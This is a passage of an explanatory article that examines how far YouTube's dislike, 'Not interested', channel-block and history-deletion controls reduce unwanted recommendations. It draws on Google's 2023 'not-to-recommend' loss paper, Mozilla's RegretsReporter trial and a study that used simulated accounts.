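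PLUM also recommends from a wider range of videos. Among long videos, 95% of its recommendations came from 2.6 times as many different videos as the older model's did, and among Shorts, from 13 times as many. This is good for people with unusual tastes, but someone trying to get rid of a topic by blocking one channel after another could have more channels to block.

The PLUM paper (He et al.) leaves ranking to future work, so it doesn't show what happens to PLUM's suggestions afterwards. A separate ranking model could still move the concert down the list if it predicts that Ruth will dismiss it.

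### From one model to the live system

YouTube says on its Help page that it uses disliked videos to help decide what not to recommend, yet none of these papers lists dislikes among the signals its model learned from. Both can be true, because YouTube could use dislikes in a model or filter that no paper describes.

The papers are better evidence of what YouTube has used than of what it hasn't. PLUM was in production in 2025, according to He and colleagues, so the live system then included a model trained on clicks. Zhao and colleagues tested their model on real YouTube users, which shows that predicting dismissals was practical in 2019. The test doesn't show that the homepage or the Shorts feed used the same model, or that the watch page still does.

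## Google's experiment with training a recommender on dislikes

In 2023, Wang and colleagues at Google published a test of a retrieval model trained to avoid disliked content. They tested it on live users and in a simulation, so their paper is the most direct public evidence of what one dislike can do inside a recommender. In the simulation, the model recommended about 60% fewer items similar to the disliked one than it did given the same history without the dislike. On the live homepage, the rate of dislikes fell by only 2.44%.

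The engineers say only that they worked on a short-form content platform that serves billions of users. It was probably YouTube Shorts. Shuchao Bi, the paper's last author, co-founded Shorts, according to Columbia Engineering's *Exploring the Past — and Future — of AI*. The computer science bibliography dblp lists another 2023 paper by Bi, about ranking short videos in an "immersive feed", and Wang and colleagues use the same term for one of their two surfaces. They call the other the "homepage", which could be YouTube's ordinary homepage, where Shorts appear among longer videos, but the paper doesn't make this clear.

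### A model that learned only what to recommend

The engineers started from a sequential recommender, which processes a viewer's history in order and predicts what to recommend next. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier model of this type that ran on YouTube.

The model keeps a user state, a list of numbers that summarises the viewer's history. After each interaction, a recurrent neural network combines the old state with the vector of the latest video. The network learns how much of the old state to keep. If Ruth watches five tennis clips and then a clip of a jazz piano trio, her state moves some way towards jazz but still reflects the tennis.

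The model then scores each video by s · v, the dot product of Ruth's user state s and the video's vector v. It turns the scores into probabilities, p, with a softmax, the same formula the 2016 retrieval network used. Unlike that network, it accounts for the order of the videos in her history.

For each video that someone liked or watched, the usual training loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that video. The loss is 4.6 when p is 0.01 and 0.69 when p is 0.5, so training to reduce the loss raises p.

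This loss has no term for a video that the model should not have recommended. In the system Chen and colleagues describe, a recommendation that nobody clicked earned a reward of zero and caused no training update. The engineers also left it out of the user state, reasoning that the viewer had probably not noticed it.

Engineers can also give a retrieval model negative feedback as an input feature, include rejected videos among the examples they contrast with a positive one, or train the model to predict rejections as a side task. Wang and colleagues argue that without its own training objective, such feedback does little to correct the model when its recommendations miss a viewer's interests. Later stages such as ranking then have to make the correction.

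### The "not-to-recommend" loss

The engineers added a second loss, −log(1 − p), for videos with negative feedback. Since p is the probability of recommending the video, 1 − p is the probability of not recommending it. The full loss is:

loss = −Σ rᵢ log pᵢ − Σ wᵢ log(1 − pᵢ)

The first sum covers positive examples and the second covers negative ones. The weights rᵢ and wᵢ set how much each example counts. If the model gives the trio clip a probability of 0.5 and Ruth dislikes it, the second sum grows by 0.69 times the weight. If the model had given it a probability of 0.01, the sum would grow by only 0.01 times the weight, because the model was already unlikely to recommend the clip.

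A simpler approach would be to keep the usual loss and give disliked videos a negative weight, which turns −log p into log p. Lowering p lowers this loss too, so the model also learns to avoid the video. But log p has no lower bound, so training keeps pushing p down even when it is already close to zero.

To see why, let z be the clip's score, s · v, before the softmax turns it into a probability. A small increase in z raises p by p(1 − p) times that increase. The slope of each loss with respect to z is therefore:

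- for −log(1 − p): 1/(1 − p) × p(1 − p) = p
- for log p: 1/p × p(1 − p) = 1 − p

Training moves the score against the slope, so the slope measures how hard each loss pushes the clip down.

| Probability of the clip | Push from −log(1 − p) | Push from log p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

When the probability is 0.5, the two losses push it down equally hard. At 0.01, the "not-to-recommend" loss has almost stopped pushing, while the negatively weighted loss pushes 99 times as hard as the other and nearly twice as hard as it did at 0.5.

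The negatively weighted loss also has no minimum. It is −0.69 when the model gives the clip a probability of 0.5, −4.6 at 0.01 and −9.2 at 0.0001, so the model can always reduce its total loss by lowering the clip's probability further, even if this disturbs what it has learned about everything else. The "not-to-recommend" loss, by contrast, can't fall below zero.

Wang and colleagues call the problem "gradient blow-up", though the slope becomes infinite only when measured against p, where it is 1/p. Measured against the score, it never exceeds one, but a steady push can still do harm. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied the same negated loss in language models, where researchers had used it to make a model forget particular texts. The model's general abilities quickly collapsed and it began to produce gibberish. Zhang and colleagues trace the collapse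 to the same cause, a push that stays constant even after the model has forgotten the text.

Engineers could also use reinforcement learning, which YouTube had already used for retrieval, and give a disliked video a negative reward. Wang and colleagues warn that the same problem can return there because the catalogue is so large. The method that Chen and colleagues used scales each update by the new model's probability for the video divided by the older system's. With millions of videos, both probabilities can be tiny while their ratio is still close to one, in which case the update against the disliked video doesn't shrink.

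Because of this fading, dislikes affect training much less than positive feedback does when a video's probability is low. Suppose two videos each have a probability of 0.001, and Ruth enjoys one and dislikes the other. With equal weights, training pushes the first up about 1,000 times harder than it pushes the second down. The engineers therefore had to tune the weights, which they say depend on how strong the feedback is, how often people give it and how large the two losses are relative to each other. They don't publish the values they chose.

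### From one clip to similar clips

The loss penalises only the video that Ruth rejected, so it isn't obvious why she should see fewer other piano trios. By itself, the formula even raises their scores, because the softmax probabilities must add up to one and whatever the rejected clip loses goes to the other videos. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), which used the same loss to make language models repeat themselves less, derives how much each score changes. If the rejected clip has a probability of 0.2, training lowers its score by 0.2. It raises the score of a tennis clip with a probability of 0.4 by 0.1, and that of another piano trio with a probability of 0.1 by 0.025.

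But the model can't set each score separately, because every score depends on the same user state. The easiest way to lower the rejected clip's score is to change the user state for histories like Ruth's so that it points less towards that clip's vector. The other trio has a similar vector, so its score drops as well, usually by more than the 0.025 it would have gained. Ruth's rejection therefore lowers the scores of clips with similar vectors, whether or not she meant to reject them.

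Ruth's own dislike makes almost no difference to this training, so the model can respond to her in particular only if the dislike is also an input feature. The engineers marked each item in the input to show whether the viewer had disliked it. They recorded skips less directly, through the time the viewer spent on the item.

The mark records in the model's input that Ruth disliked the trio, and the loss trains the model on what people who have disliked one trio tend to reject next. With the mark alone, the model can still learn that such people watch fewer trios afterwards, but only from what they choose to watch.

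### Dislikes on the homepage

The live tests compared several versions of the model with one that ignored dislikes. On the homepage, they changed the dislike rate as follows.

| How the model used dislikes | Change in dislike rate |
|---|---|
| As an input feature and a training label | −2.44% |
| By dropping disliked items from the viewer's history | −0.84% |
| As an input feature only | −0.34% (not significant) |

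These are relative changes, so a fall of 2.44% would reduce 1,000 dislikes to about 976. Wang and colleagues don't publish the underlying rate or say how many people took part.

Dropping disliked items is similar to what Ruth could do by deleting the clip from her watch history. In this test, dropping the items had about a third of the effect of training the model on the dislikes.

Training on dislikes also reduced the rate at which people disliked the same creator more than once, by 9.60%. The engineers take this as a sign that, after a dislike, the model recommended less content similar to what the person had disliked.

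The number of people who dismissed a recommendation fell by 2.05%, although the engineers hadn't trained this version on dismissals. The number of viewers fell too, by 0.14%, far too little to explain the drop in dismissals but statistically significant by the paper's test. On a homepage with a billion viewers, that would be 1.4 million people. The engineers present the result as a better experience for users, and it probably was, but a company that watches its audience figures closely might hesitate over it.

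The 2.44% fall in dislikes is similar to the 2.57% that *USM* (2024) reports for a survey-based model at TikTok. Large recommenders have usually been tuned for years, so even small gains can be worth keeping. Chen and colleagues, for example, kept a change that raised YouTube viewing time by 0.07%.

The figure covers dislikes by all users, however, including people who had never disliked anything before, so it doesn't measure how much pressing the button changes a viewer's own recommendations. Some of the fall may have come from the training labels changing recommendations for everyone, for example by making the model recommend fewer clips of a kind that many people dislike. Ruth would benefit from that even if she never pressed the button.

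### The immersive feed and skips

The same change had a smaller effect in the immersive feed, where dislikes fell by 1.10% and repeat dislikes of a creator by 7.10%. The engineers also used a model that predicts survey answers to estimate how much of what people watched had satisfied them. Unsatisfied consumption fell by 0.35%, while satisfied consumption didn't change. The recommender had learned to leave out some bad recommendations, but apparently not to find better ones to replace them.

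Asking a few people what they enjoyed may guide recommendations at least as well as learning from the dislike button. The survey-based retrieval model that Christakopoulou and colleagues tested reduced dislikes by almost exactly as much as training on dislikes did. It also cut unsatisfying engagement by 0.93% and raised satisfied engagement by 0.23%. The two tests ran at different times and possibly on different surfaces, so the similar drop in dislikes could be a coincidence.

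The engineers then tried skips as negative labels in the immersive feed, expecting them to help because skips are much more common than dislikes. Wang and colleagues report that overall enjoyment rose by 0.40% and the diversity of recommendations by 0.88%. Repeat skips of the same creator fell by 1.44%. The number of people who spent at least an hour a day on the platform rose by 0.61%.

The paper doesn't define "enjoyment", and people aren't always glad afterwards that they spent an extra hour watching short videos. Learning from dislikes slightly reduced the number of homepage viewers, whereas learning from skips increased heavy use. If both results hold generally, a platform has a stronger commercial reason to learn from skips than from dislikes.

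### One dislike in two copies of the same history

The live tests couldn't show how the model responds to a particular dislike. To test this, the engineers used a method from *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (Yao, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) to simulate two viewers who were identical apart from one click.

Yao and colleagues had asked how to tell whether a food recommender causes unhealthy eating or just reflects what people already like. Their answer was to let simple artificial users interact with the real recommender, for example by always picking the top recommendation or picking one at random. The aim is to see how the system reacts when its designers know exactly what the user did and why. The artificial users aren't meant to resemble people, since modelling people realistically is at least as hard as building a good recommender.

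Wang and colleagues adapted the method as follows:

1. A simulated user consumes 49 recommended items, behaving at random.
2. At the 50th item, the simulation splits into two copies with the same history.
3. In one copy, the user spends a long time on the item. In the other, the user spends the same long time on it and then dislikes it.
4. The model produces its next recommendations for each copy.
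5. The engineers count what share of those recommendations comes from the same creator as the 50th item, and what share comes from the same cluster of related content.

They ran this 2,000 times. Responsiveness is the relative difference between the two copies.

| Model | Same content cluster | Same creator |
|---|---|---|
| No dislike signals | No response | No response |
| Dislikes as an input feature only | −22.7% | −22.8% |
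| Dislikes as an input feature and a training label | −60.8% | −64.1% |

Without a dislike, 20 of Ruth's next 100 recommendations might come from the trio's cluster. A dislike would reduce that to about 15 if the model used dislikes only as an input feature, and to about eight if it also used them as training labels.

The zero at the top was inevitable, because a model that receives no information about dislikes receives two identical histories and must make the same recommendations for both. Yao and colleagues kept the model fixed during the simulation, so a version that used dislikes only as training labels would also have scored zero, for the same reason.

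The comparison is demanding in some ways, because both copies of the user had watched the item for a long time, which is normally a strong sign of interest. For the same reason, the simulation shows what disliking the item adds to watching it, not the combined effect of the two. Suppose five of Ruth's 100 recommendations were piano trios before she opened the clip, and watching it to the end would have raised that to 20. A 60% cut leaves eight. The dislike has removed 12 trios, but Ruth still sees three more than before she opened the clip and may reasonably conclude that it backfired.

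The simulation also covers only the next set of recommendations, so it can't show whether the effect lasts for a week or fades after another 50 videos. And the simulated histories come from random behaviour, so they poorly represent someone who has watched jazz every evening for a year. A single dislike might count for less against a history like that.

### How 60% became 2%

The simulated and live results seem to disagree because they measure different things. The simulation counts one model's recommendations immediately after a dislike. The live test counts dislikes on the finished homepage across all users, and for most of them the model probably had no recent dislike of anything similar to respond to.

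Repeat dislikes of the same creator allow a fairer comparison with the simulation, because only people who had already disliked that creator could give one. They fell by 9.60%, about four times the overall fall but still far below the 64.1% reduction in the simulation.

Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the rest of the system. Chen and colleagues describe their YouTube model as "one of many candidate generators", all of which feed a separate ranking model. Suppose the old model retrieved ten videos from a creator Ruth dislikes, and the new one retrieves only four of them. If other models retrieve five of the missing six, the ranking model still receives nine of the ten.

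The ranking stage may also have been hiding most of those videos from Ruth already. Better retrieval can only remove videos from her screen that the later stages would have let through. Wang and colleagues describe the benefit of their method partly as fewer unwanted recommendations "slipping through the system".

The version with only the input feature cut similar recommendations by almost 23% in the simulation, but its effect on the live dislike rate was too small to distinguish from zero. One model can therefore respond sizeably to dislikes without a detectable change in the company's overall figures. Likewise, a 2.44% fall in all dislikes doesn't mean that a person who presses the button gets only 2.44% fewer similar videos.

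Nobody has published how much a dislike reduces similar videos on the screen after every stage has run, which is the figure that would matter most to Ruth. The engineers could have run their simulation on the whole system instead of one model, but the paper reports no such test.

### After the experiment

The paper is short, appeared in the industry track of a 2023 conference on recommender systems, and has had only one version since. All its evidence comes from engineers testing their own method on their employer's platform, and outsiders can't repeat the live tests. Still, the design is good, and the engineers published unfavorable results, such as the loss of viewers and the lack of change in satisfied consumption.

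They don't say whether the platform adopted the new loss permanently, whereas Chen and colleagues say that their method became YouTube's production model. The training formula that Google later published for PLUM doesn't include the new loss, but other retrieval models running alongside PLUM may have used it.

In August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that YouTube had brought in modelling experts from Google DeepMind to improve its understanding of Shorts videos and its recommendation algorithms. YouTube had removed the dislike button from Shorts two months earlier. If the experiment took place on Shorts, viewers there can no longer send the signal it tested.

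Wang and colleagues say their loss function would work with other kinds of feedback, and "Not interested" is an obvious candidate. It might give a cleaner result than dislikes, since someone can click it on the homepage without first watching the video. But they didn't train on "Not interested" clicks or simulate them, so the 60% figure applies only to dislikes.

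## Mozilla's randomised trial with 22,722 users

Unlike Google's engineers, Mozilla couldn't test individual models, so it measured the recommendations that reached people's screens after every stage of YouTube's system had run. In *Does This Button Work?*, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) reported that channel blocks prevented 43% of bad recommendations, while dislikes prevented only 12%. They judged all the controls inadequate. The experiment was well designed, but the percentages are harder to interpret than they look, and the 43% for channel blocks may be too low.

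### How the trial worked

Mozilla's extension, RegretsReporter, added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's video player and to every recommendation. Participants had an equal chance of being assigned to each of six groups. In four groups, pressing the button sent YouTube a dislike, a "Not interested" click, a channel block or a request to delete the video from watch history, depending on the group. In the control group, pressing it sent nothing. The sixth group had no button, so that Mozilla could test whether making feedback easier led people to give more of it, which it did.

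Between 2 December 2021 and 26 June 2022, 22,838 people opted in. Mozilla removed 116 who looked like bots or behaved very unusually, which left 22,722. YouTube showed them about 568 million recommendations, or 25,000 each, and press reports emphasised the total. But about two thirds of the people who had the button for rejecting videos never pressed it. The other 6,147 rejected 30,314 videos. If they were spread evenly, each of the five groups had only about 1,200 people who had rejected anything, which is still a lot for an experiment run without YouTube's help.

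Random assignment made the groups comparable, but it also meant that participants couldn't choose the signal that suited their complaint. Ruth would normally block a channel because she dislikes it. In the trial, she might have pressed the button because one concert was badly recorded, and the extension might have blocked a channel she enjoys. Or it might have asked YouTube to delete the concert from her history when she had never watched it, which would presumably do nothing. The results average all these cases, and a control may work better when viewers choose it for the right purpose.

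A dislike on YouTube normally comes with a view, but the button in Mozilla's extension let participants dislike a recommended video they hadn't opened. If this made any difference, it probably made dislikes look more effective than they normally are.

### Counting similar videos

Mozilla paired each rejected video with every video that YouTube later recommended to the same person. If someone rejected a piano trio concert and YouTube then recommended a cat video, a tennis match and another piano trio, there would be three pairs. Only the last would count as a bad recommendation, because the two videos are similar. The bad recommendation rate is the percentage of pairs that are bad.

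People who reject many videos count more in this measure. Someone who rejects ten videos and then sees 1,000 recommendations contributes 10,000 pairs, while someone who rejects one video and sees the same number contributes 1,000. Mozilla also tried averaging by rejected video and by participant, and found no meaningful difference.

Mozilla had enough information about the videos to analyse 163 million pairs, too many for people to check. Twenty-four graduate students at the University of Exeter labelled 44,434 of them using the titles and thumbnails, and watched the videos when necessary. Each student had a 20-hour contract, so they spent at most about 40 seconds per pair on average. They judged 22% of the pairs bad and 75% acceptable, and were unsure about the rest.

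The students followed a written policy that covered several kinds of similarity, such as a shared subject, person, opinion or controversy. Thoughtworks' *The RegretsReporter User Controls Study*, a post about the method, acknowledges that videos about two different video games may look alike to someone who doesn't play but quite different to a fan. The standard was broad enough that if Ruth rejected a retired champion's rambling match analysis, highlights of that champion's best final could count as a bad recommendation because the same person appears in both.

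The researchers used the labels to train a model to label the remaining pairs. The model compared the two videos' titles, descriptions and transcripts, and checked whether the videos came from the same channel. In tests, its labels matched the students' 91% of the time.

Because bad recommendations are rare, even a good model can produce more false alarms than real cases. If 20 of 1,000 video pairs are similar and the model wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, it raises 49 false alarms. Researchers can correct the total by calibrating the model, which means adjusting its probabilities to match how often people find the videos similar. Small differences between groups are harder to recover, and according to Thoughtworks, the model was "not quite accurate enough" to do so. Mozilla therefore used the model to estimate the overall rate and the students' labels to compare the groups.

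### What 12% and 43% mean

The table combines Mozilla's published percentages with the underlying rates, as given in Tubefilter's *Does disliking a video keep it out of your YouTube recommendations?* (2022).

| What the button sent | Bad pairs, among those students labelled | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39% | – |
| "Not interested" | 35% | 11% |
| Dislike | 35% | 12% |
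| History deletion | 28% | 29% |
| Channel block | 22% | 43% |

The last column compares each group's rate with the control group's 39%. For channel blocks, the rate was 22%, about 43% lower.

Journalists often misread these numbers. The 39% is a share of pairs, but Tubefilter took it for the share of people in the control group who received bad recommendations. Lodewick (2022), in *YouTube’s ‘dislike’ button doesn’t stop you from seeing videos you don’t want*, called the 43% a "success rate", which makes it sound as if 57 of every 100 blocks fail.

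The model estimated that about 2.3% of all the control group's pairs of rejected and recommended videos were similar. The students saw a much higher rate, 39%, because Mozilla gave them random pairs only for the first few days. After that, it chose pairs with a wide range of predicted similarity so that they would see enough similar ones to train the model.

Mozilla's web page on the results, *Does this button work?*, says the percentages come from "high-risk video pairs" that the students assessed. These were probably only some of the pairs they labelled, because they judged 22% of all their pairs bad. That can hardly be the average of five groups whose rates run from 22% to 39%.

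At the 2.3% baseline, about 23 of Ruth's next 1,000 recommendations would resemble the concert she rejected if her button sent nothing. A 12% cut would leave about 20, a difference she would be unlikely to notice, and a 43% cut would leave about 13. This is only a rough illustration, because the researchers measured the cuts on the selected pairs, not on everything YouTube recommended.

The 2.3% also applies to each rejected video separately, so if Ruth had rejected ten videos on unrelated subjects, up to 23% of her recommendations could resemble one of them.

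Mozilla acknowledges that the rates among the selected pairs are too high to represent all recommendations, but says that comparisons between groups are still valid. If it selected pairs in the same way for every group, a lower rate in the sample points to a lower rate overall, but the size of the reduction may differ between the sample and all recommendations.

If 10,000 pairs from the control group include 230 bad ones, the students receive all 230 plus about one in 27 of the others, or 360, so 39% of the pairs they see are bad. If 22% of a sample selected the same way from 10,000 channel-block pairs is bad, those 10,000 must include about 103 bad pairs. A drop from 230 to 103 is a cut of 55%, although the share of bad pairs in the sample fell by only 43%. The share falls more slowly than the number because removing bad pairs also makes the sample smaller.

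The same calculation raises the figure for dislikes from 12% to about 15%. These aren't corrected results, because the researchers selected pairs by predicted similarity without knowing in advance which were bad, and that selection could have distorted the comparison in other ways. But the example shows that Mozilla's best-known conclusion, that even the most effective control prevents less than half of bad recommendations, may not hold for recommendations as a whole.

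The four percentages also come without margins of error. Pairs from the same person tend to resemble each other, so the results are less precise than the number of pairs suggests. A cautious estimate would treat each of the roughly 1,200 people in a group as a single observation, which gives a margin of error of about four percentage points for the difference between two groups. The channel-block group was 17 points below the control group and the history-deletion group 11 points below, so both effects are almost certainly real. The dislike and "Not interested" groups were only four points below, about the same as the margin of error, so those effects are less certain. The gap between 11% and 12% is too small to show which of those two buttons works better.

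### Blocked channels and other channels

The trial's most reliable measurement is the share of recommendations that came from the rejected video's own channel, because the researchers could count these without anyone judging similarity. That share fell from about 0.4% to 0.1% after a channel block. Mozilla saw the same pattern when it looked only at the first week, so the remaining recommendations weren't just the result of old blocks wearing off. Some participants may have found a video from the blocked channel through search and watched it, which would have given YouTube a reason to recommend the channel again. Mozilla couldn't rule this out but thought it unlikely to explain every case.

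Channel blocks also reduced similar videos from other channels, which YouTube had never promised. When Mozilla left out pairs from the same channel, the block was still the most effective of the four signals. The overall figures suggest this too. Recommendations from the rejected channel fell by 0.3 percentage points, or 13% of the 2.3% baseline. If the block prevented more than 13% of all bad recommendations, the rest of the reduction must have come from other channels.

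Mozilla offers two possible explanations. People who see fewer videos from a channel also click on fewer videos of that kind, which may lower YouTube's estimate of their interest. Alternatively, YouTube may treat a block as a complaint about more than the channel. The first process would take time, but the trial found no significant change in the controls' effects over the weeks, which slightly favours the second explanation.

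### The homepage, the watch page and the following weeks

The controls had more effect on the homepage than on the watch page. Mozilla suggests that YouTube needs feedback less on the watch page because it already knows what the person is watching. This fits YouTube's account of its main signals. The extension recorded only these two pages and worked only in a browser, so the trial did not cover the Shorts feed or YouTube's television app.

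The researchers compared recommendations from the first week after a rejection, the first four weeks, and later. *The ‘You’ in YouTube matters very little*, a news article about the trial, puts the general decline in bad recommendations at ten percentage points or more, which is larger than the effect of a dislike.

In the case Mozilla chose to publicise, however, the control failed. In December 2021 a participant rejected a video called "A Grandma Ate Cookie Dough For Lunch Every Week", and the extension removed it from their watch history. Over the next three months, according to Mozilla, YouTube recommended dozens of videos with similar titles, about people who had swallowed glow sticks, cough syrup or a lava lamp. It also recommended the cookie dough video again. Deleting the video may have helped it return, since YouTube may no longer have had a record that the participant had seen it.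 The example shows how badly a control can fail, but Mozilla picked it from more than 30,000 rejections, so it can't show how often that happens.

### YouTube's reply

YouTube objected that the researchers had misunderstood what the controls are for. In Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*, YouTube spokesperson Elena Hernandez said that viewers can block a video or a channel from future recommendations. According to Mezha.Media's summary of a report in The Verge, Hernandez explained that "Not interested" removes one video and "Don't recommend channel" removes one channel. YouTube doesn't try to stop recommending everything about a topic, opinion or speaker. On this view, the controls haven't failed if Ruth is recommended a piano trio from another channel, even immediately after her click.

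This is a fair objection to a broad definition of similarity. In one of Mozilla's examples, a participant rejected a Fox News clip in which Tucker Carlson attacked Justin Trudeau, and was later recommended a clip of Carlson complaining about transgender people. YouTube can't tell from one click whether the participant wanted to avoid Carlson altogether or had just had enough of Canadian politics.

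But YouTube's explanation is narrower than what it told its users. In 2022 its Help page said there were "several ways to influence these recommendations", as Lodewick reported. The page now says that "Not interested" helps to inform what YouTube should avoid recommending, which implies that the button does more than remove one video. In the trial, blocking a channel also reduced recommendations of similar videos from other channels, so YouTube's system evidently does more with a block than Hernandez described.

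Hernandez's warning about echo chambers, in which people see only opinions they already hold, is a good reason to be careful with political videos. Someone who rejects one video about vaccines should still be recommended others, including ones that might correct a mistake.

The echo-chamber argument is much weaker for a lot of what people rejected. One participant objected in January to a video of a cow in pain, which included a picture of a discoloured hoof. Deccan Herald reported that in March YouTube recommended "There Was Pressure Building in This Hoof", with another graphic picture. Hiding videos like these would not put anyone in an echo chamber. YouTube also narrows people's feeds whenever it gives them more of what they already watch, so it is odd to worry about variety only when they ask for less of something.

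YouTube also said its surveys showed that people were generally satisfied with their recommendations. That may well be true, but most people rarely press the buttons and could be satisfied for other reasons, so we can't tell from the surveys whether the buttons work.

### Mozilla's standard

Since viewers have no better tools, the Mozilla Foundation says the existing ones should at least be "reasonably effective" against a particular topic or channel. It also argues that viewing habits are a poor guide to what people want recommended. Participants said they sometimes watched guilty pleasures, fell for clickbait, or opened a video by accident. Mozilla therefore wants YouTube to consider giving feedback more weight than watch time, and to let people exclude keywords or types of content. In Engadget's *YouTube’s ‘dislike’ barely works, according to new study on recommendations*, Ricks called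 inferring preferences from behaviour instead of asking people "a little bit of a paternalistic way to operate".

Letting users list keywords to exclude would address much of the echo-chamber objection. If Ruth added "jazz" to her list, YouTube wouldn't have to guess how much she wanted to exclude, and she could remove the word later. This supports adding a new control, but it doesn't show that a single click on an existing one should have removed all jazz. The trial couldn't show that either, because it measured how many similar videos YouTube recommended, not how many it should have recommended.

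Some of Mozilla's language also goes further than its data. In its executive summary, reproduced in *YouTube's 'Dislike' Button Doesn't Do What You Think* (Price, 2022), Mozilla calls the controls' effect "negligible", which is defensible for dislikes but not for channel blocks. Tubefilter pointed out that Firefox competes with Google's Chrome, so criticism of YouTube could help Mozilla's business. Mozilla was also campaigning on the issue and asks readers to sign a petition on the results page. None of this makes the measurements wrong, but it is a reason to give them more weight than Mozilla's descriptions of them.

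### Volunteers, later viewing and single clicks

People who install an extension to investigate YouTube's recommendations are probably unhappier with them than most viewers. TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want* noted that the researchers said their volunteers were "not a representative sample". The groups can still be compared with each other, since all of them consisted of volunteers, but the effects could be larger or smaller for other people.

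Some features of the trial probably made the controls look weaker than they are. Participants could still use YouTube's own buttons, and Mozilla had explained in a blog post that "Stop Recommending" might not send YouTube any feedback. If people in the control group also disliked or blocked what they had rejected, YouTube would have received feedback from the group that was supposed to send none, shrinking the measured difference between the groups.

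Participants also kept watching whatever they liked. If Ruth rejects a piano trio and then watches three jazz singers, YouTube has good reason to keep recommending jazz. Mozilla concedes that later viewing may justify some of the recommendations it counted as bad. Such viewing happened in every group, so it can't explain the differences between the groups, but it can make those differences smaller. The trial is therefore better evidence of what a click achieves in ordinary use than of how much weight YouTube gives the click itself.

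The broad definition of similarity could hide a strong effect on close matches. In a hypothetical control group, 15 of every 100 bad recommendations are near-copies of the rejected video, and the other 85 share only a subject or a person with it. A dislike that removed 12 of the near-copies and none of the others would prevent 80% of the near-copies but only 12% of all bad recommendations. Mozilla's 12% is therefore consistent with the 60% cut that Wang and colleagues measured in their simulation, which covered a narrower group of related videos in the output of a single model.

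Most participants also gave YouTube little feedback. Those who used the button rejected about five videos each on average, possibly on five different subjects. Someone who wanted to be rid of a topic would click again every time it appeared. In a test by Liu and colleagues, simulated accounts did this with "Not interested", one of the two weakest signals in Mozilla's trial, and unwanted recommendations on the homepage fell by 88% on average.

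## Simulated accounts that tried to remove a topic

The 88% comes from an experiment with simulated accounts. Liu and colleagues filled each account's homepage with a single topic, then had a script repeatedly try one way of removing it. The scripts didn't watch other videos between clicks, so the experiment avoids the main complication in Mozilla's trial. But hardly anyone rejects videos this persistently, and few people have a viewing history made up of 40 videos on one subject.

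### Forty videos, then forty attempts

The researchers ran 140 accounts over five days in August 2022, and 139 of them finished. Each account had one of four topics: the Alt-Right, a white nationalist movement; antitheism, the active criticism of religion by atheists; the US political left; or the US political right. Earlier studies had compiled lists of channels for each topic. Each account watched 40 videos from the channels on its list, for up to 30 minutes each, and then tried 40 times to remove the topic, using one of seven strategies. Each combination of topic and strategy had five accounts.

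Some accounts either disliked the videos they had watched or deleted them from their watch history. For others, the script looked for the first homepage recommendation from a channel on its list. Depending on the account, it then clicked "Not interested", blocked the channel, or opened the video and disliked it. A sixth group watched videos from politically neutral news outlets. The control group only refreshed the homepage.

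Not every one of the 40 attempts included a click. When the homepage showed nothing from the listed channels, the script refreshed the page and counted that as an attempt. An effective button soon leaves no videos to reject, so the "Not interested" accounts may have clicked far fewer than 40 times. Liu and colleagues don't report the number of clicks.

They recorded ten recommendations from the homepage and ten from the watch page at three points: at the start, after the 40 videos, and after the 40 attempts. Two researchers then labelled every recommended channel as on or off topic, presumably because judging each video would have taken much longer. This method can mislabel individual videos. A music video from an Alt-Right channel counts as Alt-Right, and a science channel's occasional video about atheism doesn't count as antitheism.

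### What each strategy did to the homepage

As intended, watching the videos raised the average topic share of the homepage from 7% to 28.5%. The table shows how that share then changed. The before and after figures are averages across the four topics, and the last two columns give the average relative change and the number of topics with a statistically significant fall.

| Strategy | Topic share before | Topic share after | Average change | Significant falls |
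|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | 28.5% | 3.5% | −88% | 4 of 4 |
| Deleting watched videos | 26.5% | 7% | −77% | 3 of 4 |
| Channel block | 34.5% | 18% | −49% | 4 of 4 |
| Disliking watched videos | 26.5% | 14.5% | −45% | 2 of 4 |
| Watching neutral news | 26% | 16% | −38% | 2 of 4 |
| Opening and disliking recommended videos | 30% | 20% | −30% | 2 of 4 |
| Only refreshing | 26% | 34% | +32% | None |

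Only "Not interested" and the channel block produced a significant fall in all four topics. With so few accounts, though, significance depends more on how consistently the topic's share fell than on how far. The researchers' test compares each account's topic share before and after. In its exact one-sided form, five accounts can pass the usual 5% threshold only if the share falls in all five, which would happen by chance about once in 32 tries. That is probably why a drop from 20% to 4% wasn't significant among Alt-Right accounts that disliked watched videos, while a drop from 26% to 16% was significant among Political Right accounts that watched neutral news.

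The five strategies that used YouTube's controls produced significant falls in 15 of 20 tests. Chance alone would have produced about one, so the controls almost certainly changed the homepage.

The order of the strategies is less certain. "Not interested" worked better than the channel block in every topic, but its lead over history deletion comes entirely from antitheism, where deletion cut the topic share only from 32% to 24%. In two of the other topics, deletion removed every on-topic video from the recorded recommendations. The channel-block accounts also happened to start with a higher topic share than the rest, before any account had rejected anything. Ranked by the topic share left at the end, the block did worse than disliking watched videos and even worse than watching neutral news.

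The accounts that tested deletion had watched 40 videos and deleted 40. This erased nearly their whole viewing history, so it isn't surprising that most of them went back to something like a new account's homepage. The experiment doesn't show how well deletion works for someone like Ruth, who has years of tennis in her history and would want to delete only the jazz.

The "Not interested" accounts ended with a topic share of 3.5%, half of what the accounts had before watching anything. Their clicks may therefore have done more than cancel the effect of the viewing. But the difference is only between seven recommendations out of 200 and an expected 14.

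Watching neutral news is the strategy closest to those in earlier audits, which tried to change recommendations by having accounts watch something else. As Liu and colleagues recount, Tomlein and colleagues (2021) found that accounts got fewer conspiracy videos after watching many videos debunking the theory. Haroon and colleagues (2023) balanced a politically one-sided feed by having accounts watch mostly videos from the other side. Both methods left some of the unwanted content in place and filled the feed with a replacement topic that the viewer may not want either. They are also slower than clicking "Not interested", which takes seconds and, in this experiment, removed more than twice as much of the topic as watching the news did.

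### Topic shares that rose after dislikes

In two groups, the topic share rose after the accounts disliked videos. It rose from 26% to 34% for Political Right accounts that opened and disliked recommended videos, and from 24% to 28% for Political Left accounts that disliked videos they had already watched. Neither increase is good evidence that dislikes backfire.

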